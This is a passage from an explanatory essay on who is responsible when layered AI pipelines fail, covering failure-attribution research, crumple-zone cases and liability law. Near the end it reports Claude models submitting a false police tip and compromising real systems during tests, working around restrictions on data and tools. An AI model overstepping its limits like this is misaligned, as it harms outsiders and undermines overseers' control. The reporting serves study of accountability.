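Gains can be smaller when the aim is to estimate an error rate. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) presents a method that learns which questions need more human answers to correct the AI's predictions. In a simulation, the method needed up to 22.7% fewer answers to match the accuracy of splitting them equally among the questions, but in a real survey it needed only 4.5% fewer.

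Systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

Tan and colleagues recommend keeping some random full reviews, because AI errors are correlated and can go unnoticed in the parts people don't see. The insurer could use half its 190 reviews for randomly chosen denials and half for cases the meta-evaluator flags as doubtful. The random half alone would contain about 1.2 wrongful denials a day, more than twice as many as the present sample, and would give the manager a basis for vouching.

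Whoever sets this split also decides what people won't see. Tan and colleagues' rule never selected ethics, which appeared in fewer than 4% of the reviews, so they recommend that organisations choose some subjects that people must always examine. An insurer might require people to examine any denial that could leave someone without a home.

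## After a failure, can anyone establish which layer failed?

Suppose the claimant complains, and an investigator at the insurer opens the file on the storm-damage denial. The log shows that the task agent misread the exclusion, all three judges approved the refusal, and the meta-evaluator let it stand. To work out which of these actions changed the outcome, the investigator also needs to know what would have happened if one of the components had acted differently, and no log records that.

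### Replaying the denial

The investigator might notice that none of the judges compared the refusal with the exclusion's wording. But the judges didn't do this for the day's 2,000 correct denials either, so the omission explains little by itself. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that someone who labels a finished record can't tell a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it. They want causal claims to rest on counterfactual replay, which means restoring the system to a point partway through the run, changing one thing, and letting it continue.

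For the storm-damage denial, the replays might go like this:

| Change | What follows | Is the claim paid? |
|---|---|---|
| The task agent reads the exclusion correctly | The judges have no denial to examine | Yes |
| One judge rejects the refusal | The refusal passes by two votes to one, and the meta-evaluator receives a split verdict | Only if the split leads the meta-evaluator to reopen the case |
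| Two judges reject the refusal | The panel blocks it | Yes |
| The meta-evaluator reopens the case | The pipeline decides the claim again | Yes, if the second decision is right |
| Reviewers read 4% of decisions instead of 2% | The case has a 4% chance of reaching a reviewer | Rarely |

The second row shows why the investigator has to rerun every step after the change. If she edited one vote but kept the meta-evaluator's old verdict, she would be assuming that a dissent could not change that verdict.

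Three of these changes each avert the harm more or less on their own, so replay doesn't identify a single cause. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes this problem in a failure that requires two mistakes. If the investigator varies one mistake at a time and leaves the other in place, each looks fully responsible, and the two effects add up to about twice the harm. If the other step usually goes right in the replays, each mistake looks almost irrelevant.

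Shah's remedy is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. For the insurer's pipeline, the calculation starts with a run in which all five components are right, then introduces their mistakes one at a time in random order. A component's share is the probability that the run first fails when its mistake is added. The task agent and the meta-evaluator get 35% each, and each judge gets 10%. If the investigator counts the three judges as one component because they follow the same instructions, the task agent, the panel of judges and the meta-evaluator get a third each. The shares therefore depend partly on how she divides up the pipeline, and they measure only causal contribution.

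### Why one replay isn't enough

In the table, the investigator writes in the correct output herself. She may also want to know whether the meta-evaluator would have caught the error on another attempt, since a language model can give different answers to the same input. Shah points out that this happens with hosted models even when the user sets the randomness to zero, because the provider's hardware processes requests in varying batches.

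The meta-evaluator's 50% miss rate could mean that it always misses the same half of the wrongful denials, or that it misses each one half the time. If the investigator replays the case once and the meta-evaluator reopens it, either the original miss or the reopening could have been the unusual result. If it reopens the case in 10 of 20 replays, its true reopening rate is probably between 30% and 70%, so chance played a large part in the original miss. If it reopens the case in none of the 20, it probably can't detect this kind of error, although the true rate could still be as high as 14%. The difference affects the repair, because running the meta-evaluator twice would halve the number of wrongful denials that get past it if its misses are random, but wouldn't reduce the number if it always misses the same ones.

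A replay may also fail to reproduce the original conditions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which software tools fail at random, then restored several copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers, and recording it removed every difference. The experiment didn't involve a language model. The final score was the same in every run, so comparing only the outcomes would not have revealed the differences.

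The insurer's investigator should therefore first replay the case unchanged and check the result against the log. She also needs a copy of the pipeline that can't send real payments or letters. Shah's method leaves out tools with real side effects, and Shah has validated it only on small artificial cases with known answers.

### How well automated attribution works

Replays are resource-intensive, so most researchers test whether a model can find the fault by reading the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this, Who&When. It contains 184 logs from 127 multi-agent systems that failed at tasks such as finding information on the web. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total identifying the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

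The best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure gave a model the whole log at once and was right 53.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for random guessing. The best method for identifying the step responsible showed the model one step at a time and was right 14.2% of the time, barely better than the 12% or so expected from guessing.

Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several, they choose the earliest. That is reasonable for a team of agents answering a question, but it doesn't suit a pipeline built to catch errors. The insurer's task agent always acts first, and a correct decision from it would always have prevented the wrongful denial, so the decisive error would always be the task agent's and never a judge's. Shah instead chooses the latest step at which a fresh attempt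 could still have changed the outcome. If the meta-evaluator sometimes reopens the case in replays, that step is the meta-evaluator's.

Later methods are much more accurate on the benchmark. Most of them trace how information passes from step to step to separate the original error from later steps that repeat it. The method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found the exact step in 50.0% of the logs from automatically generated systems and 32.8% of the longer logs from a hand-built one. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) named the right agent in 72.3% of all the logs and the exact step in 52.7%, which appears to be the best result so far on the full set.

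Liao and colleagues have a model judge whether a repair would have worked, without re-running the failed system. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes an approach that re-runs the later steps if software can execute them and otherwise has a model predict what they would have produced.

On a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, Deng and colleagues found the exact step in 80.3% of the 300 logs they tested. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators inserted an error into runs that had succeeded and kept only those that then failed, so the labels are based on an actual intervention. But the new logs are much easier. With the same underlying model, simply reading the whole log at once finds the step in 69.7% of them, up from 17.9% on the original benchmark.

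Part of the reason may be that inserted errors leave traces. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that looked at each step without seeing the others. It still found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the benchmark's systems. In one of the two, the agent's written reasoning stops immediately after the inserted error. Models trained on that system's labels scored almost perfectly, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added more reasoning after the error. Untrained models lost at most 9 points. This is a reason to be cautious about methods that learn from labelled failures, such as *RecordRoute* (2026), which outscored the methods it was compared with on Who&When Pro.

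The same problem could lead an insurer to pick the wrong attribution tool if it tests tools only on errors its own staff inserted. On another benchmark, a classifier that read one turn at a time found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of inserted errors and 54.5% of natural ones.

There may also be no single right answer. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought had led to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The experts had different ideas of what the agents should have done, for instance whether to search the web first or write code. Some of the disagreement may only reflect how strict each expert was, since they could mark as many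 steps as they liked. But the insurer's staff could easily disagree too about what each layer should have done. One might expect the judges to compare policy wordings, while another might think this was the task agent's job.

Attribution is more reliable for patterns than for single cases. On the logs from the hand-built system, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified which agent made decisive errors most often, even though they were often wrong about individual logs. An insurer with dozens of wrongful denials a day could use such a tool to decide which layer to examine first, but it would be a poor basis for telling one claimant what went wrong with her claim.

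### Asking the agents

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz et al., 2026) has the agents that did the work investigate the failure. Each agent reviews the session from its own position, reports on its own conduct and the other agents', and votes privately on which component was at fault. In a simulated trading firm with twelve agents, the combined vote found the planted fault in 85.3% of runs, while a single model reading everything found it in 53.9%. On 121 of the Who&When logs, the vote scored 55.4% and the single model 30.6%. The vote did better in all nine combinations of model and test, although one of the differences was small enough to be due to chance.

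The comparison is somewhat biased toward the agents because the tally used the true number of faulty components, which a real investigator wouldn't know. The single model could name any number of components or none.

In the trading firm, letting the agents read each other's reports before voting lowered accuracy by 49 percentage points with two of the three models. The sessions contained a harmless oddity, a data feed with financial results from the future, and most of the reports mentioned it. After reading them, many agents kept their original suspect but added the analyst who used that feed. That analyst then received at least as many votes as the real culprit. An insurer that has several models investigate a denial should therefore collect their verdicts separately.

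The single model also tended to miss faults at the start of the chain. In a simulated rehabilitation clinic, 180 trials had a fault by the diagnosing doctor, the first agent to act. The single model identified the exact fault in only 3 of them, and usually blamed a later component or found no fault. The agents' full procedure, which included sharing reports and questioning each other, identified it in 45. But with two of the three models, the agents blamed the one human who took an active part, a parent pressing for too many sessions, in only 5 of the 100 trials where the parent was at fault. This is a serious weakness if an investigation is meant to find out what people did.

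These reports are useful as interpretations of the record, but an agent's view of its own responsibility may not tell us much about how it behaves. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) paired 800 agents, all running on Llama-3.3-70B, in a game that people had already played. Each agent chose how far to venture towards a larger reward and a more dangerous predator, and the midpoint of the pair's choices determined the outcome for both. The two agents then divided the credit or blame between them.

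Both people and agents claimed slightly more credit for successes than blame for failures. People who gave more weight to their partner's interests when choosing showed less of this bias. Among the agents, this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. Okada and colleagues conclude that the agents' judgements of responsibility had largely no connection to their willingness to compromise, and they warn against relying on such self-reports for oversight.

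The warning is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. The study used one model in a two-player game, and even among people the link was weak, with a correlation of −0.25. The agents also accepted more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice, much as people did, so their judgements weren't arbitrary. If someone at the insurer gives a judge model the log and asks "why did you approve this?", the model will produce new text about the log. That text may suggest something to test in a replay, but it isn't a recollection of the decision.

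### When the fault lies in the design

Investigators who look only for a faulty agent can miss faults in the system's design or in how its agents coordinate. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues sorted failures into 14 types, covering design, coordination and verification. They derived these types from 150 logs, and their full collection has more than 1,600. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) summarises the results as showing that poor system design and coordination breakdowns do as much harm as errors by individual models.

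Such labels have the weakness that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe. Cemri and colleagues themselves found that verification failures were also common in successful runs. Their better evidence comes from redesigning systems and measuring the effect. The redesigns produced improvements of 9.4% and 15.6%.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an agent is "sometimes the wrong causal unit", because the defect may have entered through shared data, a gap in the checks or a decision about how to control the system. Suppose the insurer's database had supplied last year's exclusion, and the task agent had read it correctly. Changing the agent's decision in a replay would still get the claim paid, so the agent would look like the cause. Only a replay with the correct exclusion in the file would reveal the database error. The investigator therefore needs to vary each component's inputs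 as well as its outputs.

### What an investigation needs on record

She can do this only if the pipeline kept the inputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduces a benchmark called TraceElephant and shows a Who&When case in which the agents' outputs alone leave the cause ambiguous, while the full inputs largely resolve it. TraceElephant's records therefore include inputs, tool use, the configuration of each agent and the structure of the system, along with an environment in which to run it again. For the insurer, a similar record would include:

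| Record | What the investigator can check with it |
|---|---|
| The version of every model, prompt and policy database in use that day | Whether a replay runs the same system |
| Everything each component received, including earlier verdicts | Whether a component misread its input or received the wrong one |
| Every verdict with its reasons, including those of outvoted judges | Which corrections would have changed the result |
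| The voting rule, reopening threshold and sampling rate, with the author and date of each change | Whether a rule let the error through, and who chose it |
| The randomness settings and the method of drawing the sample | How much of the outcome was chance |
| Who could pause the pipeline or reverse a decision, and what warnings they had received | Whether a person had a real opportunity to act |

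The record in the last row is the easiest to forget, because no model needs it to run. The outside developer will own some of the other records and may withdraw the model version that made the decision, which would make an exact replay impossible.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also recommends recording an automated tool's proposed explanation separately from the attribution that somebody signed. This is sensible because the best tools are wrong about the exact step nearly half the time, and a tool's guess could otherwise end up in a personnel file as a finding.

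### From a component to a person

Tools that return a single name often have a judgement about responsibility built into them. When several repairs would have worked, Liao and colleagues' method chooses between them using "responsibility-boundary principles", such as rules for deciding between the agent that wrote a plan and the agent that carried it out. This helps a developer who needs somewhere to start debugging. But if the choice is between the analyst who wrote the judges' instructions and the manager who approved them, the two of them would dispute it.

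Suppose the investigator suspects the instructions. She writes a version that tells the judges to compare each refusal with the signed policy, and runs the panel 50 times with each version. The panel blocks the refusal 48 times with the new instructions and never with the old ones. This is good evidence that the wording made a difference, but she wrote the new version knowing what the error was. To be fair to the analyst, she should test instructions that somebody might have written beforehand, and also try them on an ordinary day's claims. Instructions that would have caught this error might also block hundreds of correct refusals, and then the analyst may have had good reason not to use them.

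She would still need to find out what the analyst knew and had the authority to change, which would require dated test results, messages between departments and interviews with the people involved. If the legal team reworded the exclusion in March and never told the analyst, replaying the judges would not reveal that.

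## Who gets the blame in practice?

Few failures are investigated as thoroughly as this one, and people often decide whom to blame long before an investigation ends. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the person who was closest to the controls.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish thinks that when an automated system fails, a human operator can take the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash so that the people inside don't absorb the force.

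One of her examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted in 1979. Operators had shut off pumps that would have kept water flowing, which turned a small accident into a serious one. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full. A pipe had been clogging for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming it mainly on human error. Expert reports later complicated that account, but a television documentary was still repeating it twenty years after the accident.

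In aviation, the rules can push blame towards the operator. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. American regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. A badly designed handover therefore doesn't count as an autopilot malfunction, so only the pilot can be at fault. An insurer could accidentally write the same rule by defining its pipeline as sound whenever a person has the power to reverse a decision. Every wrongful denial would then count as that person's mistake.

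Elish expects crumple zones after some failures, broadly those that become public at once, where somebody at the controls could see trouble and the machine did more or less what its makers built it to do. By contrast, when a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame went to the software and the manufacturer. Nearly two years passed between the first overdose and the news reports, and by then investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians could tell something was wrong only from patients who felt pain, and the machine had failed to do what its designers intended.

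She chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is. The operators at Three Mile Island also made real mistakes, and blaming them is unfair only to the extent that the blame exceeds their control over events. One part of the prediction, that people hold someone more responsible when that person's partner is a machine, is easier to test.

### Dividing blame between a person and an AI

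Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, tested this in four experiments with 1,801 people recruited online. Participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. For some of them the team was a person and an AI system, and for others it was two people. They then learned that an investigation had found the team responsible for a mistake, with no hint about which member had made it. They divided the responsibility by moving a slider from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant more for the person. (In the teams of two people, the number is the share of the participant or of "Employee 1".)

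| Experiment | Team's mistake | Whose share | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Discriminatory lending | The participant's | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| 2 (602 people) | Falsified financial information | Another employee's | 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| 2 | Wrong file numbers | Another employee's | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| 3 (296 people) | Loans that customers couldn't repay | The participant's | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
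| 4 (601 people) | Discriminatory lending | Another employee's | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Discriminatory lending | The participant's | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |

The last column gives the difference between the two averages in standard deviations, where by the usual convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The person's share was larger with an AI teammate every time. This held for serious and trivial mistakes, and when participants had to assign the extra responsibility to themselves. In the fourth experiment, participants assigned themselves less responsibility than they assigned a stranger called Jo, but an AI teammate raised both shares by about the same amount.

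Nyilasy and colleagues think that people see the AI as having less autonomy, so they look to the human for the error of judgement. In the second experiment, ratings of autonomy accounted statistically for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which an AI teammate raised the person's share of responsibility. However, participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings to justify their earlier answer. Two other explanations had less support. Participants with an AI teammate didn't feel a significantly greater threat to their self-worth, and although they attributed much less of a mind to the AI, this didn't account for the effect.

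People also disagreed more than the averages show. In the scenario with falsified information, the standard deviation was 23 points with an AI teammate and 11 with a human one. When both members were human, most people had no reason to favour either and probably stayed near the middle. An AI teammate gave them a reason to move the slider, usually towards the person but sometimes towards the machine. In the first experiment, the participants' average share was below half even with an AI teammate.

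Other research finds that people readily "blame the bot". Nyilasy and colleagues cite work on customers' anger at chatbots, and a 2024 review by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues on people blaming AI more than humans for the same error. They suggest that their results differ because the earlier studies treated the person and the machine as separate, whereas people who see them as a team ask which member had discretion. That could be right, but all four of their experiments described a team, so none tested whether the description makes the difference. People who use AI can also blame themselves less. In *The Interviewer's Perspective*, a 2026 study of interviewers who received AI suggestions during the conversation, participants insisted that the decisions were theirs, but one said he would feel "less guilty" if a suggested question backfired.

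The experiments support only part of Elish's claim. Participants used a slider to divide blame between the employee and the AI, so they couldn't blame the manager who had paired the two, the company that built the AI or the bank. Elish worries that those are the parties who escape blame. Nyilasy and colleagues also treat an even split as correct, since the scenarios gave no reason to suspect either one. But someone who thinks software can't bear moral responsibility, as Porter and colleagues do, has good reason to put more than half the blame on the employee, the only person available. The result would then show people refusing to blame a machine rather than blaming an operator unfairly. An experiment closer to the insurer's pipeline would let participants divide the blame for a denial among the reviewer, the analyst, the manager, the developer and the company, and would tell them what each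 could have done. The four studies were not preregistered, and they measured what people said about imaginary loans, not whom they would punish.

### Workers who explain decisions they didn't make

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers about the AI systems they use every day. The six in healthcare received suggestions from software and made the final decision themselves. The five in management roles or under automated management received shift assignments or recommendations from the system, which people expected them to follow. The five in finance had the least authority. Software approved or refused a loan, and they had to tell the customer.

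Lee and colleagues describe an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers remain accountable for outcomes after some or all of the authority has moved to the AI. They call such a worker an "explainer-of-record". One banker said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". A loan officer had two customers who were friends in very similar situations. The system approved one and refused the other, and all he could do was apologise. Two branch managers recalled bankruptcies that had followed medical bills or natural disasters. They believed from experience that the system had missed something, but it gave them little opportunity to add the missing context or change the decision.

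The insurer has such a person too, the employee who answers the phone when the claimant calls. She wasn't on the list of people who shaped the storm-damage denial. She didn't write the judges' instructions or choose the sampling rate, and she may see only the word "denied" and a clause number, but the claimant will be angry with her.

Workers who have some authority may face more scrutiny when they use it. A recruiting director said that after the AI made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Someone who follows a bad recommendation can blame the system, while someone who overrides a good one has to answer for the mistake alone. If the insurer asks its reviewers to justify every reversal but not the denials they uphold, it gives them a reason to uphold denials, even though their names will still be on the files when a denial turns out to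 be wrong.

The study is small, and it recruited participants through university mailing lists and flyers in workplaces. Each of the three roles came from a different line of work, so the study can't separate the effect of having to explain a machine's decision from the effect of working in a bank. Lee and colleagues also define accountability broadly, as having to justify, explain or absorb the consequences of a decision. Their finance workers clearly explained decisions, but facing an unhappy customer is much milder than losing a job or going to court, and interviews with workers alone can't show how often the first leads to the others.

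### Tempe: the driver and the company

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency.

Other people's decisions had also shaped what happened in those few seconds. According to the final report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but repeatedly changed its classification of her. Engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. Uber also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking whenever its software was driving, and Elish cites an assessment that this braking would have been expected to stop the car in time. A few months earlier, the company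 had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

The driver could also have prevented the death. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone and would probably have had time to avoid the collision, or make it less severe, if she had been watching the road. She therefore had more control than the word "crumple" suggests. But Uber had asked her to stay alert while a machine did nearly everything, which people are known to do badly, and the NTSB criticised the company for doing too little about this.

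The public blamed the driver first. Elish recounts that television stations repeatedly showed video of her glancing down and then gasping, and that Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault but that charges against the driver were possible. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family, resumed testing within the year and sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

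In November 2019 the NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of drivers and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors. The NTSB investigates to prevent accidents and doesn't assign legal fault, so its findings carried no penalty for the managers responsible.

This case fits Elish's prediction most clearly, although the driver deserved some blame and it would be wrong to call her a scapegoat. Blame was still misattributed, because she is the only person with a criminal record from the case, even though many others had more influence over the design of the test.

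### Robodebt: what an inquiry could establish

Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was the Australian government's scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It used automated arithmetic, not AI. Benefits depended on what someone earned each fortnight, but the scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year. Suppose a woman earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The system would average her income to 500 dollars for every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and calculate a debt. Staff had previously looked into such discrepancies, but under Robodebt the recipient had to prove that the debt was wrong.

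The first people blamed were therefore those the scheme harmed, hundreds of thousands of whom received demands for money. Elish's account allows for similar cases. Google attributed nearly all of its early self-driving cars' accidents to the human drivers around them, and she suggests that those drivers became a crumple zone although they had never agreed to operate those cars.

Front-line staff raised concerns, but the power to stop the scheme lay with senior officials and ministers. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way would need a change in the law, and the proposal that went to cabinet the next year didn't disclose this. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal rejected debts based on averaging alone. The department neither appealed against those rulings nor changed its practice.

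A royal commission, which in Australia can compel witnesses to testify and departments to hand over documents, published its report in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, made findings about named individuals. She found that Scott Morrison, who was the responsible minister when the scheme went to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask the obvious question of why new legislation was no longer necessary. Morrison rejected the finding. Holmes also found that the head of the department running the scheme had done nothing of substance when she received information indicating that it was illegal. A sealed chapter referred other matters to bodies that could pursue them.

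Those findings were possible because the case depended on what people had known, and the government had written much of that down. The legal advice and the drafts from which the warning disappeared all had dates and recipients, so Holmes could check the excuse of ignorance against them. An investigator at the insurer who wanted to know whether the analyst had heard about the reworded exclusion would need the same kind of evidence but could not compel anyone to produce it.

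Establishing responsibility was easier than imposing consequences. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times, but it couldn't penalise those who had already left. The national anti-corruption body declined to investigate six people Holmes had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025 after its inspector criticised how it had been made. Blame did move up the hierarchy here, contrary to the crumple-zone pattern, but this took years and an inquiry with powers that few victims of automated decisions can call on.

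### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, an AI model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police tip site, saying that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to think up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and one of those pages was on the tip site. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the last layer of defence worked, but that layer was the site's and not Anthropic's.

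The police learned of the tip on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports their complaint that this had taken months. The delay includes two lapses with different remedies. For part of that time nobody at the company had noticed the tip, which is a failure of monitoring. After someone there noticed it, the company still took time to tell the police.

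Several people could have prevented the submission. Whoever designed the exercise chose live pages over copies, and should have expected a model acting on random websites to find some forms that real people read. Thompson's test does not require anyone to have foreseen this particular form. Whoever approved the set-up could also have blocked submissions.

Anthropic's account focuses on the model. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have" as one of four categories of behaviour, alongside exploiting a software flaw and working around restrictions on data or on the model's own tools. It describes the real-world impact as minimal. Fortune quotes the company's explanation that most of the incidents were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it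 can't complete a task. That explanation seems to fit the police form less well than the other cases, because the model's task was to act on web pages, and it did so by submitting the form. The police said that "technology companies" must prevent false submissions, and did not single out an employee.

The company had divided the fault more explicitly after a more serious set of incidents that it disclosed earlier in the summer, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests built by an evaluation partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported the company's first explanation, a misunderstanding with the partner. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security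 efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. At least three parties therefore contributed, and any one of them might have prevented the incidents if the partner had cut the connection, Anthropic had checked that it was cut, or the models had stopped.

Finding the incidents also took more than one attempt. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases but missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth case, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first scan flagged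 9.2 million, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found all four known cases again and nothing else as severe, which is some reassurance that it works. But a Claude model was checking the work of Claude models, and it reviewed only the transcripts that the first scan had flagged.

The consequences fell on systems and procedures. The most immediate step was to cut web access in all internal tests (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). By the time Anthropic published its report on 9 October, it had also notified the agencies concerned and briefed the White House, and it said it was changing its training. No individual appears to have taken the blame in public. That may be fair if the people who set up the exercise made an ordinary misjudgement that did little harm, but a problem of many hands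 would look the same from outside.

The model itself arguably served as the crumple zone, since blaming a fault in its character draws attention away from the design of the task. This shifts little blame away from Anthropic, which also made the model. It would shift more at the insurer, which buys its model from another company and could use the same explanation to blame that company.

### Where blame can land in a pipeline

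These cases are too few and too different to confirm or refute Elish's prediction, but they suggest where it applies. In Tempe there was a person at the controls, and the failure was on the news the next day. Robodebt and the false tip had no operator, and the public didn't understand what had happened until months or years later. Because an operator and quick public understanding were either both present or both absent, the cases can't show which matters more. Having an operator seems more basic, since blame can't fall on the person nearest the controls if there isn't one.

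The insurer's pipeline is closer to the cases without an operator. Nobody was handling the storm-damage claim when it went wrong, and the claimant may need months to discover that the denial was a mistake. A reviewer who never received the file is hard to blame. The claimant will probably get angry at the employee who answers the phone, and formal blame will go to the company or to nobody, unless an investigator finds a document showing that a manager ignored a warning.

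The insurer could accidentally change this if it responded to the complaint by having an employee approve every denial. That employee would be a real safeguard if she had enough time, the right documents and the power to reverse the decision. If she had only 15 seconds for each file, she would catch very few errors, but her name would be on the next wrongful denial.

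## Who is liable in law?

The employee whose name is on a wrongful denial rarely has to pay for it. A court can order somebody to compensate the claimant without deciding who was morally to blame. For the storm-damage claim itself, the claimant doesn't need to prove that anyone was careless, because the policy is a contract. If it covers the damage, the insurer owes her the money, no matter which model applied the exclusion wrongly or how thoroughly the insurer had tested it.

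Her other losses are harder to recover. She paid rent elsewhere for months, and rain came through the unrepaired roof and ruined the floors. Suppose also that the insurer bought its task agent from one company, its judges from a second and its meta-evaluator from a third. She has no contract with any of the three, so to recover from them she must rely on a statute or on tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence.

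### Four doctrines and four companies

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. If the analyst's careless instructions to the judges amount to a tort against the claimant, the insurer is liable. The doctrine doesn't apply to the judges, because software can't commit a tort. It also doesn't usually make a business liable for the wrongs of its independent contractors, such as the insurer's suppliers. The main exception is for non-delegable duties, where a business may hand over the work but stays liable for how it is done. California courts have treated an insurer's duty to handle claims in good faith as non-delegable.

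Negligence requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and a resulting loss of a kind the law compensates. Causation is easier to prove against the judges' supplier than against any single judge, because the panel would have blocked the denial if the supplier's product had worked. The duty of care is a bigger obstacle. Courts are generally reluctant to make a business liable to strangers for purely financial loss, such as a delayed payment or months of rent. The claimant has a better chance of recovering for the ruined floors, because they are damage to property.

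Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. American courts disagree about when software counts as a product, and they also generally exclude purely financial loss. The supplier of a component is usually liable only if the component itself was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it. A judge model that misses 20% of wrongful denials may be no worse than its supplier promised, and the weakness may lie in how the insurer combined it with the other checks.

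If several defendants are each liable for the same indivisible loss, joint and several liability lets the claimant collect all of it from any one of them, and that defendant can then claim contribution from the others. Suppose a court finds all four companies liable for $40,000 of rain damage and divides the fault as below. The claimant collects the full amount from the insurer, which then recovers what it can from its suppliers.

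| Company | Share of fault | Final cost in dollars | Final cost if the meta-evaluator's supplier is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | 50% | 20,000 | 22,222 |
| Task agent's supplier | 25% | 10,000 | 11,111 |
| Judges' supplier | 15% | 6,000 | 6,667 |
| Meta-evaluator's supplier | 10% | 4,000 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the other three share the missing 4,000 dollars in proportion to their fault. Under several liability, where each defendant owes only its own share, the claimant would not recover that money. California applies joint liability to economic losses and several liability to non-economic losses, such as distress.

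Braham and van Hees worried that people responsible for different features of a failure could dispute their shares indefinitely. A court ends the dispute by choosing percentages, but its choice doesn't make them an accurate measure of blame. The parties may also end up paying different shares, because the supplier of the automated judges may have a contract that limits what it owes the insurer to a year's fees.

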